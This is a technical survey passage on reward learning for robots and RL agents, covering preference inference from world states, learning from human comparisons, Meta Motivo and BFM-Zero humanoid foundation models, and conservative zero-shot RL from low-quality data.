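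The inferred reward also has what Shah calls a "status quo bias" in the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. Deep RLSP assumes that s₀ is the result of Alice getting what she wanted, so the inferred reward tends to be very high at s₀, and a robot that maximized it might do nothing. Shah therefore treats the inferred reward as a starting belief about what Alice wants, which the robot updates as it interacts with her.

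A more basic objection is that the world is not how people want it to be. The host of the podcast TalkRL raised this with Shah, citing hunger, traffic accidents and dirty dishes. Shah replied that a robot able to see the whole world would notice the trucks and cargo ships that move food, and would infer that people care about eating. It might also conclude that Western countries care a lot about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah thought we might not want the robot to learn this, but that it was in some sense accurate, judging by what those countries do. So even when the method works, it recovers the preferences people have acted on, which may differ from the values they would defend. It also misses preferences that are satisfied without human effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

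### Later work

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) built directly on RLSP in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, but their aim was to model how people interpret a scene. In one task, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with letter blocks, and an observer has to guess the word from the blocks left on the table. Their algorithm samples possible pasts backward from the snapshot and possible futures forward from it. It doesn't need a fixed T, because it samples pasts of any length and the snapshot can come from the middle of the activity.

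With ten samples per goal, the algorithm's inferences were about as good as those of an earlier method that used more than 300,000 in the same small grid world. Its answers also correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 participants, which supports the idea that people reason in roughly this way about past events they didn't see. The algorithm chooses among possible goals that the researchers supply, so the experiment does not test learned features.

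Robotics researchers have used other methods to infer people's preferences from how household objects are arranged. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange objects in virtual pantries, fridges and other spaces. A language model then had to place more objects as each person would, based on that person's earlier arrangements and what was already on the shelves. It chose the same place as the person 59% of the time. ConSOR, which doesn't use a large language model and sees only the current shelves, did so 37% of the time in familiar environments.

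The language model can already group mugs with mugs, so it doesn't need exploration data to learn such categories. But it doesn't simulate how the arrangement came about, so it can't distinguish what a person did on purpose from what merely happened. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that a coffee mug left in the fridge by chance can mislead it. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) returns to hand-chosen features, such as practicality and habit, and weights them using participants' answers.

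Deep RLSP seems to have had little direct uptake. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, its public code had six forks, and nobody had updated it since May 2021, the month of the conference where the method appeared.

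## Learning rewards from human comparisons over pre-trained features

Deep RLSP infers what people want from the state in which they left their environment. When someone is available, a robot can also ask them. Most people would struggle to score how well a robot moved, but they can watch two short clips and say which one they prefer. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward to these comparisons.

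### From choices to weights

The usual model of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total reward of the states in two clips. The probability that a person prefers the second clip is

exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.73 if the second clip's total is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. The model therefore allows for mistakes, mostly between clips of similar value.

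If the reward is φ(s)·z, a clip's total is Φ·z, where Φ is the sum of the features of its states. Take the states A, B and C again, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first clip shows A and then B, so Φ = (1, 1). The second shows B twice, so Φ = (0, 2). Suppose a person prefers the second clip. Some task vectors explain this answer better than others:

| Task vector z | R₁ | R₂ | Probability of the answer |
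|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Fitting the reward means finding the z that makes all the answers together as probable as possible. The two clips differ by (−1, 1), so this answer is evidence that the second weight is larger than the first, and of nothing else. If people never made mistakes, it would rule out half of all possible directions for z. Suppose the person also prefers a clip of C twice to a clip of A twice. The difference is now (0, 2), so the second weight must be positive, and three-eighths of the directions remain. (If some z agrees with every answer, making it longer always improves the fit, so methods usually fix its length or penalize long vectors.)

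A few well-chosen questions can largely determine the weights on a short list of features. A neural network that computes rewards from raw images has far more weights, and very different rewards can fit the same answers. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly the uncertainty shrinks when the features are known. They ranked random walks by their true reward in 100 random grid worlds, each with four features. With two ranked walks, which amount to one comparison, the resulting policy fell 1.78 short of the best possible return on average. The shortfall was 0.42 with five walks and 0.02 with ten.

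### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

Atari games come with no such list of features, so Brown and colleagues had to learn one. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation or Bayesian REX, turns four consecutive screen images into 64 features. It trains them on five objectives at once:

| Objective | What the network predicts from the features | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The action between two consecutive states | Things the agent controls |
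| Forward dynamics | The features of the next few states, given the actions | Short-term changes |
| Temporal distance | The number of steps between two states in a recording | Long-term progress |
| Variational autoencoder | The screen images themselves | Everything visible |
| Ranking | Which of two clips comes from the better recording | Differences between good and bad play |

The first four objectives are self-supervised, meaning that their training targets come from the recordings, and the fifth uses preference labels. Except for the autoencoder, each objective has only one layer on top of the features, which encourages features that a weighted sum can use directly.

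After this training, Bayesian REX freezes the network and learns only the last layer, the weights z. Many weightings can explain the same comparisons, so it draws a large sample of them rather than choosing one. The better a weighting explains the answers, the more often it appears in the sample. Bayesian REX draws the sample with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that starts from a random z, changes it slightly and rescales it to length 1. If the new z makes the answers more probable, the algorithm moves to it. If the new z makes them half as probable, the algorithm moves to it half of the time. It then repeats the process from the current z.

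Sampling is fast because the features are frozen. Each recording's feature total Φ stays the same, so the algorithm computes it only once. For 12 recordings and 64 features, each new weighting z then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If every weight in the network could change, the algorithm would have to run all the recordings through the network again at each step. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 weightings in about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, which would take more than ten hours per candidate for these games.

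The 12 recordings for each game came from partly trained agents, and the game's score, not a person, supplied the 66 pairwise rankings. Brown and colleagues then trained new agents on the learned rewards, without showing them the score. They trained one agent on the average of the sampled rewards and one on the most probable reward. The table lists the better of the two results, for features trained in three ways:

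| Game | Best recording | Self-supervised only | Ranking only | All five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 180 | 4,276 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 367 | 410 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 479 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 683 | 675 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 396 | 1,482 | 1,119 |

With all five objectives, agents outscored the best recording in every game. With the self-supervised objectives alone, they fell short of it in three of the five games and scored nothing in Enduro, a racing game. So the rankings were needed to shape the features as well as to weight them. But the self-supervised features were learned from only 12 recordings of mediocre play, so the experiment didn't test features learned from broad exploration. Brown and colleagues propose that as a next step.

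Sampling many rewards also helps detect agents that exploit a flaw in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game, after almost 100,000 steps, and scores zero. Its mean predicted return across the sampled rewards was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four agents that played. But the idle agent's return varied far more between sampled rewards, with a 5th percentile of −1,557 versus 31.5 for the playing agent.

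This warning sign isn't reliable. In Breakout, a very good agent looked riskier than an idle one, because it played far better than anything in the recordings. In Seaquest, the idle agent looked good even under the pessimistic rewards. Adding one ranked recording of each misjudged agent corrected the predictions in both games. None of this helps if the features lack something important, since none of the sampled weightings can then account for it.

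### Exploring before asking questions

Bayesian REX starts with recordings that already differ in quality. An untrained agent has no such recordings, and comparing two clips of its aimless movement reveals little. PEBBLE (Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, 2021) therefore has the agent explore before people compare any clips. The agent's intrinsic reward during this stage is much like the entropy bonus in APS, so the first clips people compare can show varied behavior. PEBBLE then alternates between collecting comparisons, fitting a reward network and training the policy. Whenever the reward network changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored transition so the agent can keep learning from old experience.

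Lee and colleagues found that exploring first made each answer substantially more useful. PEBBLE keeps the policy and data from exploration, but it doesn't learn reusable features, and it trains its reward network from scratch.

Testing such methods with real people is slow, and a simulated teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher reward is unrealistic. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark from Lee, Smith, Anca Dragan and Abbeel, instead simulates flawed teachers, who may make mistakes, skip questions, call close cases a tie or give too much weight to the end of a clip. Existing methods often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers.

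Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved that exploring first can put a limit on the number of questions. Their questions are simpler than comparisons. The agent shows a person one action in one state and asks whether it is good or bad. It first explores without rewards, then picks all its questions from the recorded state-action pairs, and finally plans with the reward it has learned. The number of questions is at most about

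H · dim² / Δ²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, and Δ measures how reliable the person is. The complexity of the possible response patterns is dim, which is roughly the number of features d if the answers depend on a weighted sum of features.

To choose a question, the algorithm considers all response patterns that roughly agree with each other on the questions it has already picked. It then picks the state-action pair on which those patterns disagree most. With linear features, this disagreement is essentially the uncertainty measure that OpTI-BFM uses. The choice doesn't depend on the answers, so a person can answer all the questions in one batch.

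The proof shows that the disagreements on the first N questions add up to at most about d√N. Since the largest remaining disagreement never grows, by question N it is at most their average, or about d/√N. It falls below Δ once N is about d²/Δ², and the agent can then classify every recorded pair correctly. The factor H appears because each time step may have its own reward function.

The bound on the number of questions doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment or the accuracy of the final policy. A better policy requires more exploration, but not more questions. The bound does depend heavily on how reliable the person's answers are. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time about every action has a Δ of 0.3. If they are right only 60% of the time, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as large.

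The theorem's assumptions are strong. Rewards must be 0 or 1, and for every action, the person must be more likely to be right than wrong by a margin of at least Δ. The true response pattern must belong to a family that the algorithm knows in advance. The exploration guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states or with dynamics that are linear in known, non-negative features. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons or deep networks, so it supports the order of steps in PEBBLE but doesn't prove anything about PEBBLE itself.

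In a small simulation with a finite set of states, the algorithm needed about 70 answers to come within 0.02 of the best policy, and a version that didn't choose its questions needed about 200. The features were given in advance here too.

### When features miss what people care about

Features that a network learns from unlabeled data can describe a behavior accurately and still miss how people interpret it. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, give the example of two robot gestures, one that people interpret as fear and another as excitement. The joint angles are nearly the same, so an autoencoder gives the two gestures similar features.

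Dennler and colleagues wanted features that reflect such differences, without making people label data for that purpose. Instead, they took labels from the way people explore what a robot can do. In their first study, 25 participants customized Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find objects in a room. They chose a video for its screen, a sound and a head movement for each of four messages, such as "I'm searching". The options included 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. An interface displayed up to 100 options at a time, and participants could try any of them on the robot, which they did about 73 times each on average.

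The method, CLEA, treats the options that a participant tried as one group and the ones they ignored as another. It takes two behaviors, a and p, from the same group and a third, n, from the other group, and minimizes

max( ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + α, 0 )

This moves a closer to p than to n, until their squared distances from a differ by at least the margin α. Here φ describes a whole behavior instead of a single state. CLEA can also be combined with an autoencoder, so the features must satisfy both objectives.

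In a second study, 42 new participants each ranked five behaviors at a time, ten times. Dennler and colleagues used 70% of each person's data to fit a reward and the rest to test whether it predicted the person's choices. They compared three versions of CLEA against an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, large pre-trained networks for video and sound, and a network with random weights. For videos and sounds, CLEA combined with an autoencoder predicted choices significantly better than any method that didn't use CLEA. For head movements, no differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the network with random weights did about as well as CLEA.

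Another test skipped feature learning and trained each person's reward network directly on the raw videos, sounds or joint angles:

| Correct predictions | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEA with autoencoder | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Reward from raw input | 94% | 90% | 57% |

For videos and sounds, a network trained on raw input with a few dozen comparisons from one person did better than the purely self-supervised features, which were learned from thousands of unlabeled examples. For head movements, the network overfitted, memorizing the training choices without learning a pattern that carried over to new ones, and its 57% was barely better than guessing.

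Dennler and colleagues also fitted rewards that were plain weighted sums of 8 to 128 features. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched each person's favorite behavior over 100 comparisons. Some version of CLEA scored highest in 13 of 15 cases. With eight features for sounds, for example, the best version scored 0.44 and the variational autoencoder 0.23. However, the best version varied from case to case, and CLEA had more chances to score highest because three of the seven methods were versions of it. The second study also used behaviors chosen for their similarity to the first group's final designs, which may have favored features trained on that group's choices.

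Adding the self-supervised autoencoder to CLEA still raised its accuracy on sounds from 89% to 95% in the main test. Adding self-supervised objectives to the ranking objective similarly helped Bayesian REX in some games. Kuri's messages are an especially hard case for label-free features because they are meant to convey meaning to people, whereas a robot's walking speed is easier to recover from transitions alone.

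### Comparisons and behavioral foundation models

All of these methods learn a reward and then train a policy or search for a suitable behavior. A behavioral foundation model already has a policy for every task vector, so a person's comparisons only need to identify the right vector. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons this way with the forward-backward method (FB).

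Let B(σ) be the average of FB's backward features over a clip σ. When these features are orthonormal, the weights of a reward are also its task vector, so z can go straight into the Bradley-Terry model. For a preferred clip σ⁺ and a rejected clip σ⁻, the loss is

−log( exp(z·B(σ⁺)) / (exp(z·B(σ⁺)) + exp(z·B(σ⁻))) )

Like the ranking loss of Tu and colleagues, this loss isn't designed to reproduce exact rewards. When the features are frozen, it is convex in z, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

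Yang and colleagues tested two versions. One keeps the whole pre-trained model frozen and searches only for z. The other also fine-tunes the features, the successor measure and the policy for the task at hand, so it is no longer zero-shot. Both used exploratory data from ExORL and 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher. These are the average returns out of 1,000, over four tasks per environment and five runs. The last column is ordinary FB, which received 10,000 states with their true rewards:

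| Environment | Best earlier preference method | Frozen model | Fine-tuned model | FB with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| Point maze | 338 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

On the three robots, the frozen model did better than earlier preference methods, which had no pre-training of this kind. On two of them it also did better than FB with true rewards, although the two tests drew their labels from the data in different ways. In the maze, the frozen model failed almost completely. Yang and colleagues attribute weak results there to short clips and to areas that the exploration data rarely covers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model reached 571 with the same data and the same number of comparisons. FB with true rewards reached 399 without fine-tuning, which suggests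 that the pre-trained model had usable policies for the maze but the comparisons did not identify them. Even the fine-tuned model had a return of only 6 on one of the four goals, in the bottom right corner.

When Yang and colleagues guided the fine-tuning with a separately trained reward network instead of using FB's features directly, returns were lower on all three robots, at 537, 601 and 714. On the quadruped, reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the fine-tuned model's return by only about 10%. The model also still outperformed earlier methods when the teacher gave the wrong answer 20% of the time.

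The results with real human judgments are less clear. In three robot-hand and robot-arm tests, the fine-tuned model scored 70, 89 and 71, while the best earlier method scored 76, 75 and 70. Only the second difference is large. There are no results for the frozen model on human data, so it is still untested whether people's comparisons can pick out a good policy without further training.

*PrefO2O* (2026) tries to avoid asking people for new comparisons. It learns a shared feature space from tasks that people have already judged and uses it to generate comparisons for a new task, giving less weight to uncertain ones. The agent keeps adjusting its reward as it practices. This saves human effort when the new task resembles the old ones, but earlier judgments can't reveal preferences that are specific to the new task.

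## Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero: humanoids that take rewards, goals and motions as instructions

A task vector can only select behavior that the agent learned in pre-training, whether the vector comes from a reward function, a sentence or a person's comparisons. Exploring without rewards produced plenty of useful behavior on the simulated walker and cheetah, but it produced almost none on a humanoid until researchers added recordings of people moving.

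### Why exploration failed on a humanoid body

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained the forward-backward method (FB) on a simulated human figure with 23 powered joints. The agent, which collected its own data, learned to get roughly upright but not to stay upright. Its average return on 45 reward tasks was 24, compared with 250 for agents trained on each task separately, and it reached none of 50 goal poses. FB's loss gives the agent no incentive to try new behavior, so it explored only by adding random noise to its actions.

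METRA does reward variety, but it scored even lower, with an average return of 6. In every run, the agent learned to fall over and lie still in different positions. This satisfied its training objective well, because those positions count as diverse behavior when the features can depend on every joint. When Tirinzoni and colleagues restricted the features to the speed of the pelvis, the agent learned to move around. *METRA* (2023) had reported useful humanoid skills learned from images. Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect that the colored floor in those images and the use of only two features had steered the agent toward locomotion.

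Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained FB offline on all 30 million transitions that their successful method had collected. FB still performed much worse than that method, so the agent needed guidance about which policies to learn as well as varied experience.

### FB-CPR: motion clips as task vectors

Their method, FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization), uses motion capture clips of people as guidance. The clips record body positions and rotations but no muscle forces or motor commands, so the agent can't copy actions and has to learn for itself how to produce the movements.

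FB turns rewards and goal poces into task vectors, and the averaging formula from RLZero does the same for motion clips. All three share one space, so a clip of someone running should get a vector similar to that of a reward for running. When Tirinzoni and colleagues plotted the trained model's task vectors in two dimensions, the vectors for rewards such as running and crawling fell among those for clips of those movements. To follow a motion step by step, the agent keeps recomputing the average over a short window of upcoming frames.

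FB-CPR then trains a discriminator, a network that receives a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D(s, z) that the pair came from the clips. For real pairs, s is a state from a clip and z is that clip's own vector. For the others, s is a state the agent visited while following z. The agent's extra reward is

log( D(s, z) / (1 − D(s, z)) )

With a perfect discriminator, this is the logarithm of how much more common the pair is in the clips than in the agent's behavior. If it is four times as common in the clips, D is 0.8 and the reward is 1.39. If it is equally common in both, the reward is 0, and if it is four times as common in the agent's behavior, the reward is −1.39. The agent therefore gains by visiting states that appear in the clip but that it has neglected. Another network, Q_D, learns the long-run total of this reward, and the policy chooses actions that maximize

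F(s, a, z)·z + α Q_D(s, a, z)

where α sets the strength of the human influence.

The discriminator needs z as an input because otherwise it would accept any movement found in the clips. An agent given the task vector for crawling could then earn the extra reward by walking. In tests, removing this input made the agent worse at following motions but had little effect on reward tasks.

The agent trains on task vectors from three sources: clips, stored states used as goals, and random directions. Using only clips lowered returns on reward tasks without improving the imitation of motions, and using only random directions made everything worse. Removing F·z from the policy's objective lowered performance on both reward and motion tasks, which shows that the agent gains from more than imitation.

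### Meta Motivo against specialists

Meta Motivo is the model that Tirinzoni and colleagues trained this way, on 8,902 clips lasting 29 hours in total. The clips come from AMASS, a public collection of motion-capture data. Another 990 clips served as a test set. The table shows the average return on 45 rewards, the success rate on 50 goal poses and the share of test motions that the agent followed closely from beginning to end:

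| Method | Rewards | Goal poses | Test motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, one per task | 250 | 98% | 94% |
| Goal-TD3, trained to reach any goal | – | 44% | 91% |
| ASE | 106 | 22% | 40% |
| Meta Motivo | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| Meta Motivo, larger network | 180 | 66% | 84% |

ASE is an earlier method that combines DIAYN with a discriminator that doesn't receive the task vector. The comparison favors the reward and goal specialists, because each of their figures comes from the best of five training runs. Meta Motivo earned on average 61% of each reward task's best return, and the larger network earned 72%. Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to score the stored states, compute a task vector and run the policy for one episode.

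Results varied widely between goals. The original model nearly always reached ordinary standing poses but never reached the sitting, lying or push-up poses, which the specialists reached every time. It often got close to two of the three sitting poses without meeting the threshold. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model performs poorly on movements very different from those in its motion-capture data, especially movements on the ground.

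Fifty people also watched Meta Motivo and a specialist perform each reward and goal task, without knowing which was which. On reward tasks, they found Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of comparisons and the specialist more natural in 4%. On goal tasks, the figures were 69% and 6%. They judged the two about equally good at the reward tasks, even though the specialists earned much higher returns. At least part of that gap therefore reflects details of the reward formulas that viewers didn't see as part of the task.

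The clips also shape details of movement that a reward doesn't specify. One test reward for running was 1 whenever the body moved horizontally faster than about 1.4 meters per second and 0 otherwise, regardless of posture or direction. Meta Motivo ran forward like a person, probably because most running clips show this. Specialists trained on such loose rewards moved in completely unnatural ways.

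### Preparing the policy for a real robot

Meta Motivo controls only a simulated humanoid. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. According to *BeJEPA* (2026), a dominant approach to general-purpose humanoid control is to imitate reference motions. A controller of that kind needs a reference motion for each task, while BFM-Zero also accepts rewards and single poses.

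BFM-Zero's clips came from LAFAN1, a set of 40 recordings totaling 2.4 hours, which the researchers converted to the robot's proportions. They trained on 1,024 simulated robots at once for about 192 million steps, or 44 days of movement at 50 steps per second. They made three main changes to deal with the differences between simulation and the real robot.

A full description of the simulated body takes 463 numbers, including its height and the speed of every part, but the robot's sensors provide only 64: the angles and speeds of its joints, how fast its body is rotating, and the direction of gravity. Li and colleagues gave the full description to F, B and the networks that evaluate actions, but gave the policy only the sensor readings and a short history of readings and actions. This works because only the policy has to run on the robot. The other networks are used during training or to compute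 a task vector. The history helps the policy estimate what the sensors can't measure, such as the robot's speed.

A simulator's physics is never exactly right either. Domain randomization addresses this by training the policy in many slightly different versions of the simulator. Li and colleagues varied the mass of each body part by up to 5% and the position of the torso's center of mass by up to 2 centimeters. They also varied friction and joint positions, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots at random. A policy that copes with all these versions is less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions on the real robot.

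The remaining change was reward shaping. Six penalties discourage the robot from pushing joints to their limits, changing its actions abruptly, touching itself, tilting its feet, rolling its ankles and letting its feet slip. Another network, Q_R, learns their long-run total, so the policy now maximizes

F·z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

where the two λs are weights that the researchers chose.

Removing the penalties made little difference in simulation, and some scores improved. On the real robot, removing them made the policy highly unstable, because the policy used large motor commands that the simulator doesn't model well and placed its feet less precisely. Good simulation scores therefore aren't enough to show that a policy is ready for the robot, and Li and colleagues note that this slows this kind of research.

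### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose someone wants the robot to walk backward at 0.3 meters per second with its arms raised. On their project page, Li and colleagues build such instructions by adding two rewards. R_walk is 1 when the head is 1.2 meters high and the body moves backward at 0.3 meters per second. R_arms is 1 when the wrists are more than 1 meter above the ground. (In practice, they soften these conditions and add other terms.) With equal weights, the full reward is

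r = ½ R_walk + ½ R_arms

The first step is to score stored states with this formula. For example, a buffer might hold four equally common kinds of state, described by two learned features. One feature is 1 when the robot walks backward and −1 when it stands still. The other is 1 when its arms are up and −1 when they are down.

| Stored state | B(s) | r(s) | r(s)B(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking backward, arms up | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
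| Walking backward, arms down | (1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Standing, arms up | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Standing, arms down | (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The task vector is the average of the last column, (0.25, 0.25). Scaling it to the standard length, the square root of the number of features, gives (1, 1). This is also B(s) for a robot walking backward with its arms up, so in this example the reward and the goal give the same instruction. If walking matters three times as much as the arms, the average is (0.375, 0.125) instead.

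These two features can't represent every reward. A reward of 1 for doing both things at once, and 0 otherwise, also gives (0.25, 0.25), so the agent can't distinguish it from a reward of 0.5 for each. BFM-Zero uses 256 features and scores 400,000 stored states.

The robot then runs the policy with this fixed z, without further learning. Fifty times per second, the policy reads the sensors and outputs a target position for each of the 29 joints, and a simple controller turns these targets into motor forces. Training built the preference for human movement and the six penalties into the policy, so it doesn't maximize the person's reward alone.

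Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on similar instructions in simulation, combining moving forward at 2 meters per second with nine arm positions. Meta Motivo had an average return of 133, compared with 181 for specialists, but about 98% of raters found it more natural. Li and colleagues demonstrated walking backward with raised arms on the real robot, but did not report a success rate. They also found that scoring different random samples of stored states could produce different postures for the same reward. For an instruction to raise one wrist and keep the other low, they showed five postures that all satisfy the reward, some with clearly different arm positions.

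### Results in simulation and on the robot

To measure the effect of the changes, Li and colleagues trained an ideal version that had all the simulator's information and no randomized physics. The version for the robot, tested under randomized physics, was 2.5% worse at following motions and 11% worse at reaching poses. The gap was much larger on 24 rewards, where its average return was 222 out of a possible 500, compared with 299 for the ideal version. Some of this gap may come from the task vectors. Even for standing still, some samples of stored states led to a very poor policy.

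In a different simulator, the return was 207 and the errors on motions and poses were slightly smaller, so the policy did not depend heavily on one simulator's physics. It also followed 175 motions from AMASS, a dataset it was not trained on, about as accurately as those from LAFAN1.

On the real G1, one model followed dances, boxing and several styles of walking, and moved smoothly between goal poses. When a pose was physically impossible, the robot settled into one close to it. Most of this evidence is video. The only measurements on the robot cover six motions, and the error in its joint angles was over 40% larger than in randomized simulation, about 12° instead of 9° for a typical joint. Li and colleagues describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians (0.7°) per joint, but they seem to have divided the length of a 29-number error vector by 29, which understates the difference at each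 joint. Some of the extra error probably arose because the real robot started from a random pose.

In tests with pushes and kicks, the robot's only instruction was to hold a T-pose, standing with its arms stretched out. It stayed steady when someone kicked its leg, and took one step back to absorb a hard push. After a strong shove forward, it drew in its arms, ran several steps, slowed down and stretched its arms out again. When someone dragged it to the ground, it got up and returned to the T-pose.

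Lindahl (2025), in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, writes that the team did not have to train the robot to run after a push. No reward specified this response, but training had covered much of what the response requires. The simulator pushed the robots at random, 30% of episodes were set to start from a fall, and the clips included people falling and getting up. Neither account gives the number of pushes the team tried or how often the robot recovered.

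### Adapting the task vector to a changed body

Li and colleagues also strapped a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original task vector, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then kept the policy network fixed and searched for a better vector with the cross-entropy method, which tries many random vectors near the current one, keeps the best few and centers the next round on them. Less than two minutes of search in simulation produced a vector that kept the real robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

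A similar search over a whole sequence of task vectors reduced the tracking error for a leap by about 29% when the floor's friction had changed. Both searches require someone to know about the change, such as the extra weight, and model it in a simulator. The robot does not detect the change and adapt by itself.

### How label-free are these models?

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero learned without labels in the sense that nobody gave them task rewards during pre-training, rated their behavior or described the clips. But the clips still reflect human preferences, much as Alice's room does in the vase example, because they show which of the many possible movements people use.

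The clips influence the policies directly and the features indirectly. The loss for F and B doesn't include the discriminator, but it uses the states the policies visit, and the discriminator pushes the policies toward human movement. Starting positions have a similar effect. In Meta Motivo's training, 80% of episodes began in a state from one of the clips, so the agent experienced poses it might never have found by itself.

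Performance on reward tasks dropped when Li and colleagues replaced LAFAN1 with 6.5 hours of clips from AMASS, although the new set was more than twice as large. The test may have favored LAFAN1, since they computed the task vectors from LAFAN1 states. In another test, they kept the model fixed and changed only the states they scored. States from LAFAN1 worked better for walking in various directions, while states from the agent's own experience worked better for turning and crouching.

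Data without reward labels can still come from agents that learned with rewards. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested FB-CPR on the two-legged walker with unlabeled recordings of specialists, which had trained on 48 reward tasks and many goal poses. On 42 other tasks, FB-CPR reached 71% of a specialist's return. FB reached 52% with data from unsupervised exploration and 19% when it collected its own data.

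BFM-Zero's six penalties are ordinary rewards, with weights that people set. They rule out some ways of performing every task but don't specify a task.

Newer versions use more human guidance to take on harder problems. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to carrying, pushing and kicking boxes by adding the box and the robot's contact with it to the state, along with clips of people handling boxes. The model succeeded at carrying boxes 94.3% of the time. After the robot had fallen, it still succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a method based on planning. However, the researchers had to divide each task into phases, write a reward for each phase and specify when to switch between them.

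*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added depth sensing to a G1 so it could cross uneven ground. B receives no information about the terrain, so an instruction has the same task vector on any terrain, and the policy works out how to follow it on the ground ahead. Training needed only 40 motion recordings, all made on flat ground. But with task vectors alone, the robot could drift off course or step in place in front of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weak guidance that unsupervised training gives about overall movement. They added direct commands for heading and speed, and used two more hand-written rewards to train the policy to follow them.

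## Transfer with poor data, hidden information and changed environments

Most of the agents described so far learned from millions of varied transitions, received the full state, and performed their tasks in the environment where they had trained. Only the reward was new. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argues that real problems rarely offer such conditions. Real datasets are small and repetitive, sensors show only part of what matters, and sometimes there is no data at all. The environment can also change after training. These difficulties have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

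| What is new or missing | What goes wrong | Remedies tried |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward is new | The reward may lie outside the span of the features | Better task vectors |
| The data covers few actions | The agent overrates actions it has never seen | Penalties, or learning only from recorded actions |
| Part of the state is hidden | The agent confuses different states or different tasks | Memory |
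| The physics or layout changes | Successor features predict the wrong future | Memory, an encoder for the environment, or planning |

### Overrated actions

FB and successor-feature methods learn from the value of the action their own policy would take next, even if that action is missing from the data. Suppose three actions in a state all have a true value of 10, but the data contains only one of them. The network might estimate 10 for that action and 13 and 7 for the others. These errors average to zero, but the policy always picks the action with the estimate of 13. With a discount of 0.9, the target for every state that leads to this one is then 2.7 too high. An agent that could act would discover the mistake by trying the action, which is impossible with fixed data.

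In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found that in a simulated maze, FB predicted higher values the smaller and less varied its dataset was, while its actual returns were low.

Their remedy adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for single tasks, by adding a penalty to FB's loss:

α ( E[ F(s, a′, z)·z ] − E[ F(s, a, z)·z ] )

Here a is the recorded action, a′ is an action the agent currently rates highly, z is a random task vector, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also has a term that keeps a′ varied. Training lowers the estimates for attractive but unrecorded actions and raises those for recorded ones. In the example, the policy switches to the recorded action once the estimate of 13 falls below the recorded action's estimate. Fixed values of α gave fragile results, so the algorithm adjusts α during training.

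This version is called VC-FB, for "value-conservative". A "measure-conservative" version, MC-FB, penalizes the predicted visits F·B instead, so it predicts that unfamiliar actions lead almost nowhere. This is cautious only if rewards can't be negative. Otherwise, the agent could favor an unfamiliar action because it is predicted to avoid a penalty.

In a simple test, Jeen and colleagues deleted every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data contained enough information to reach two goals from the upper left corner. FB reached neither goal and VC-FB reached both.

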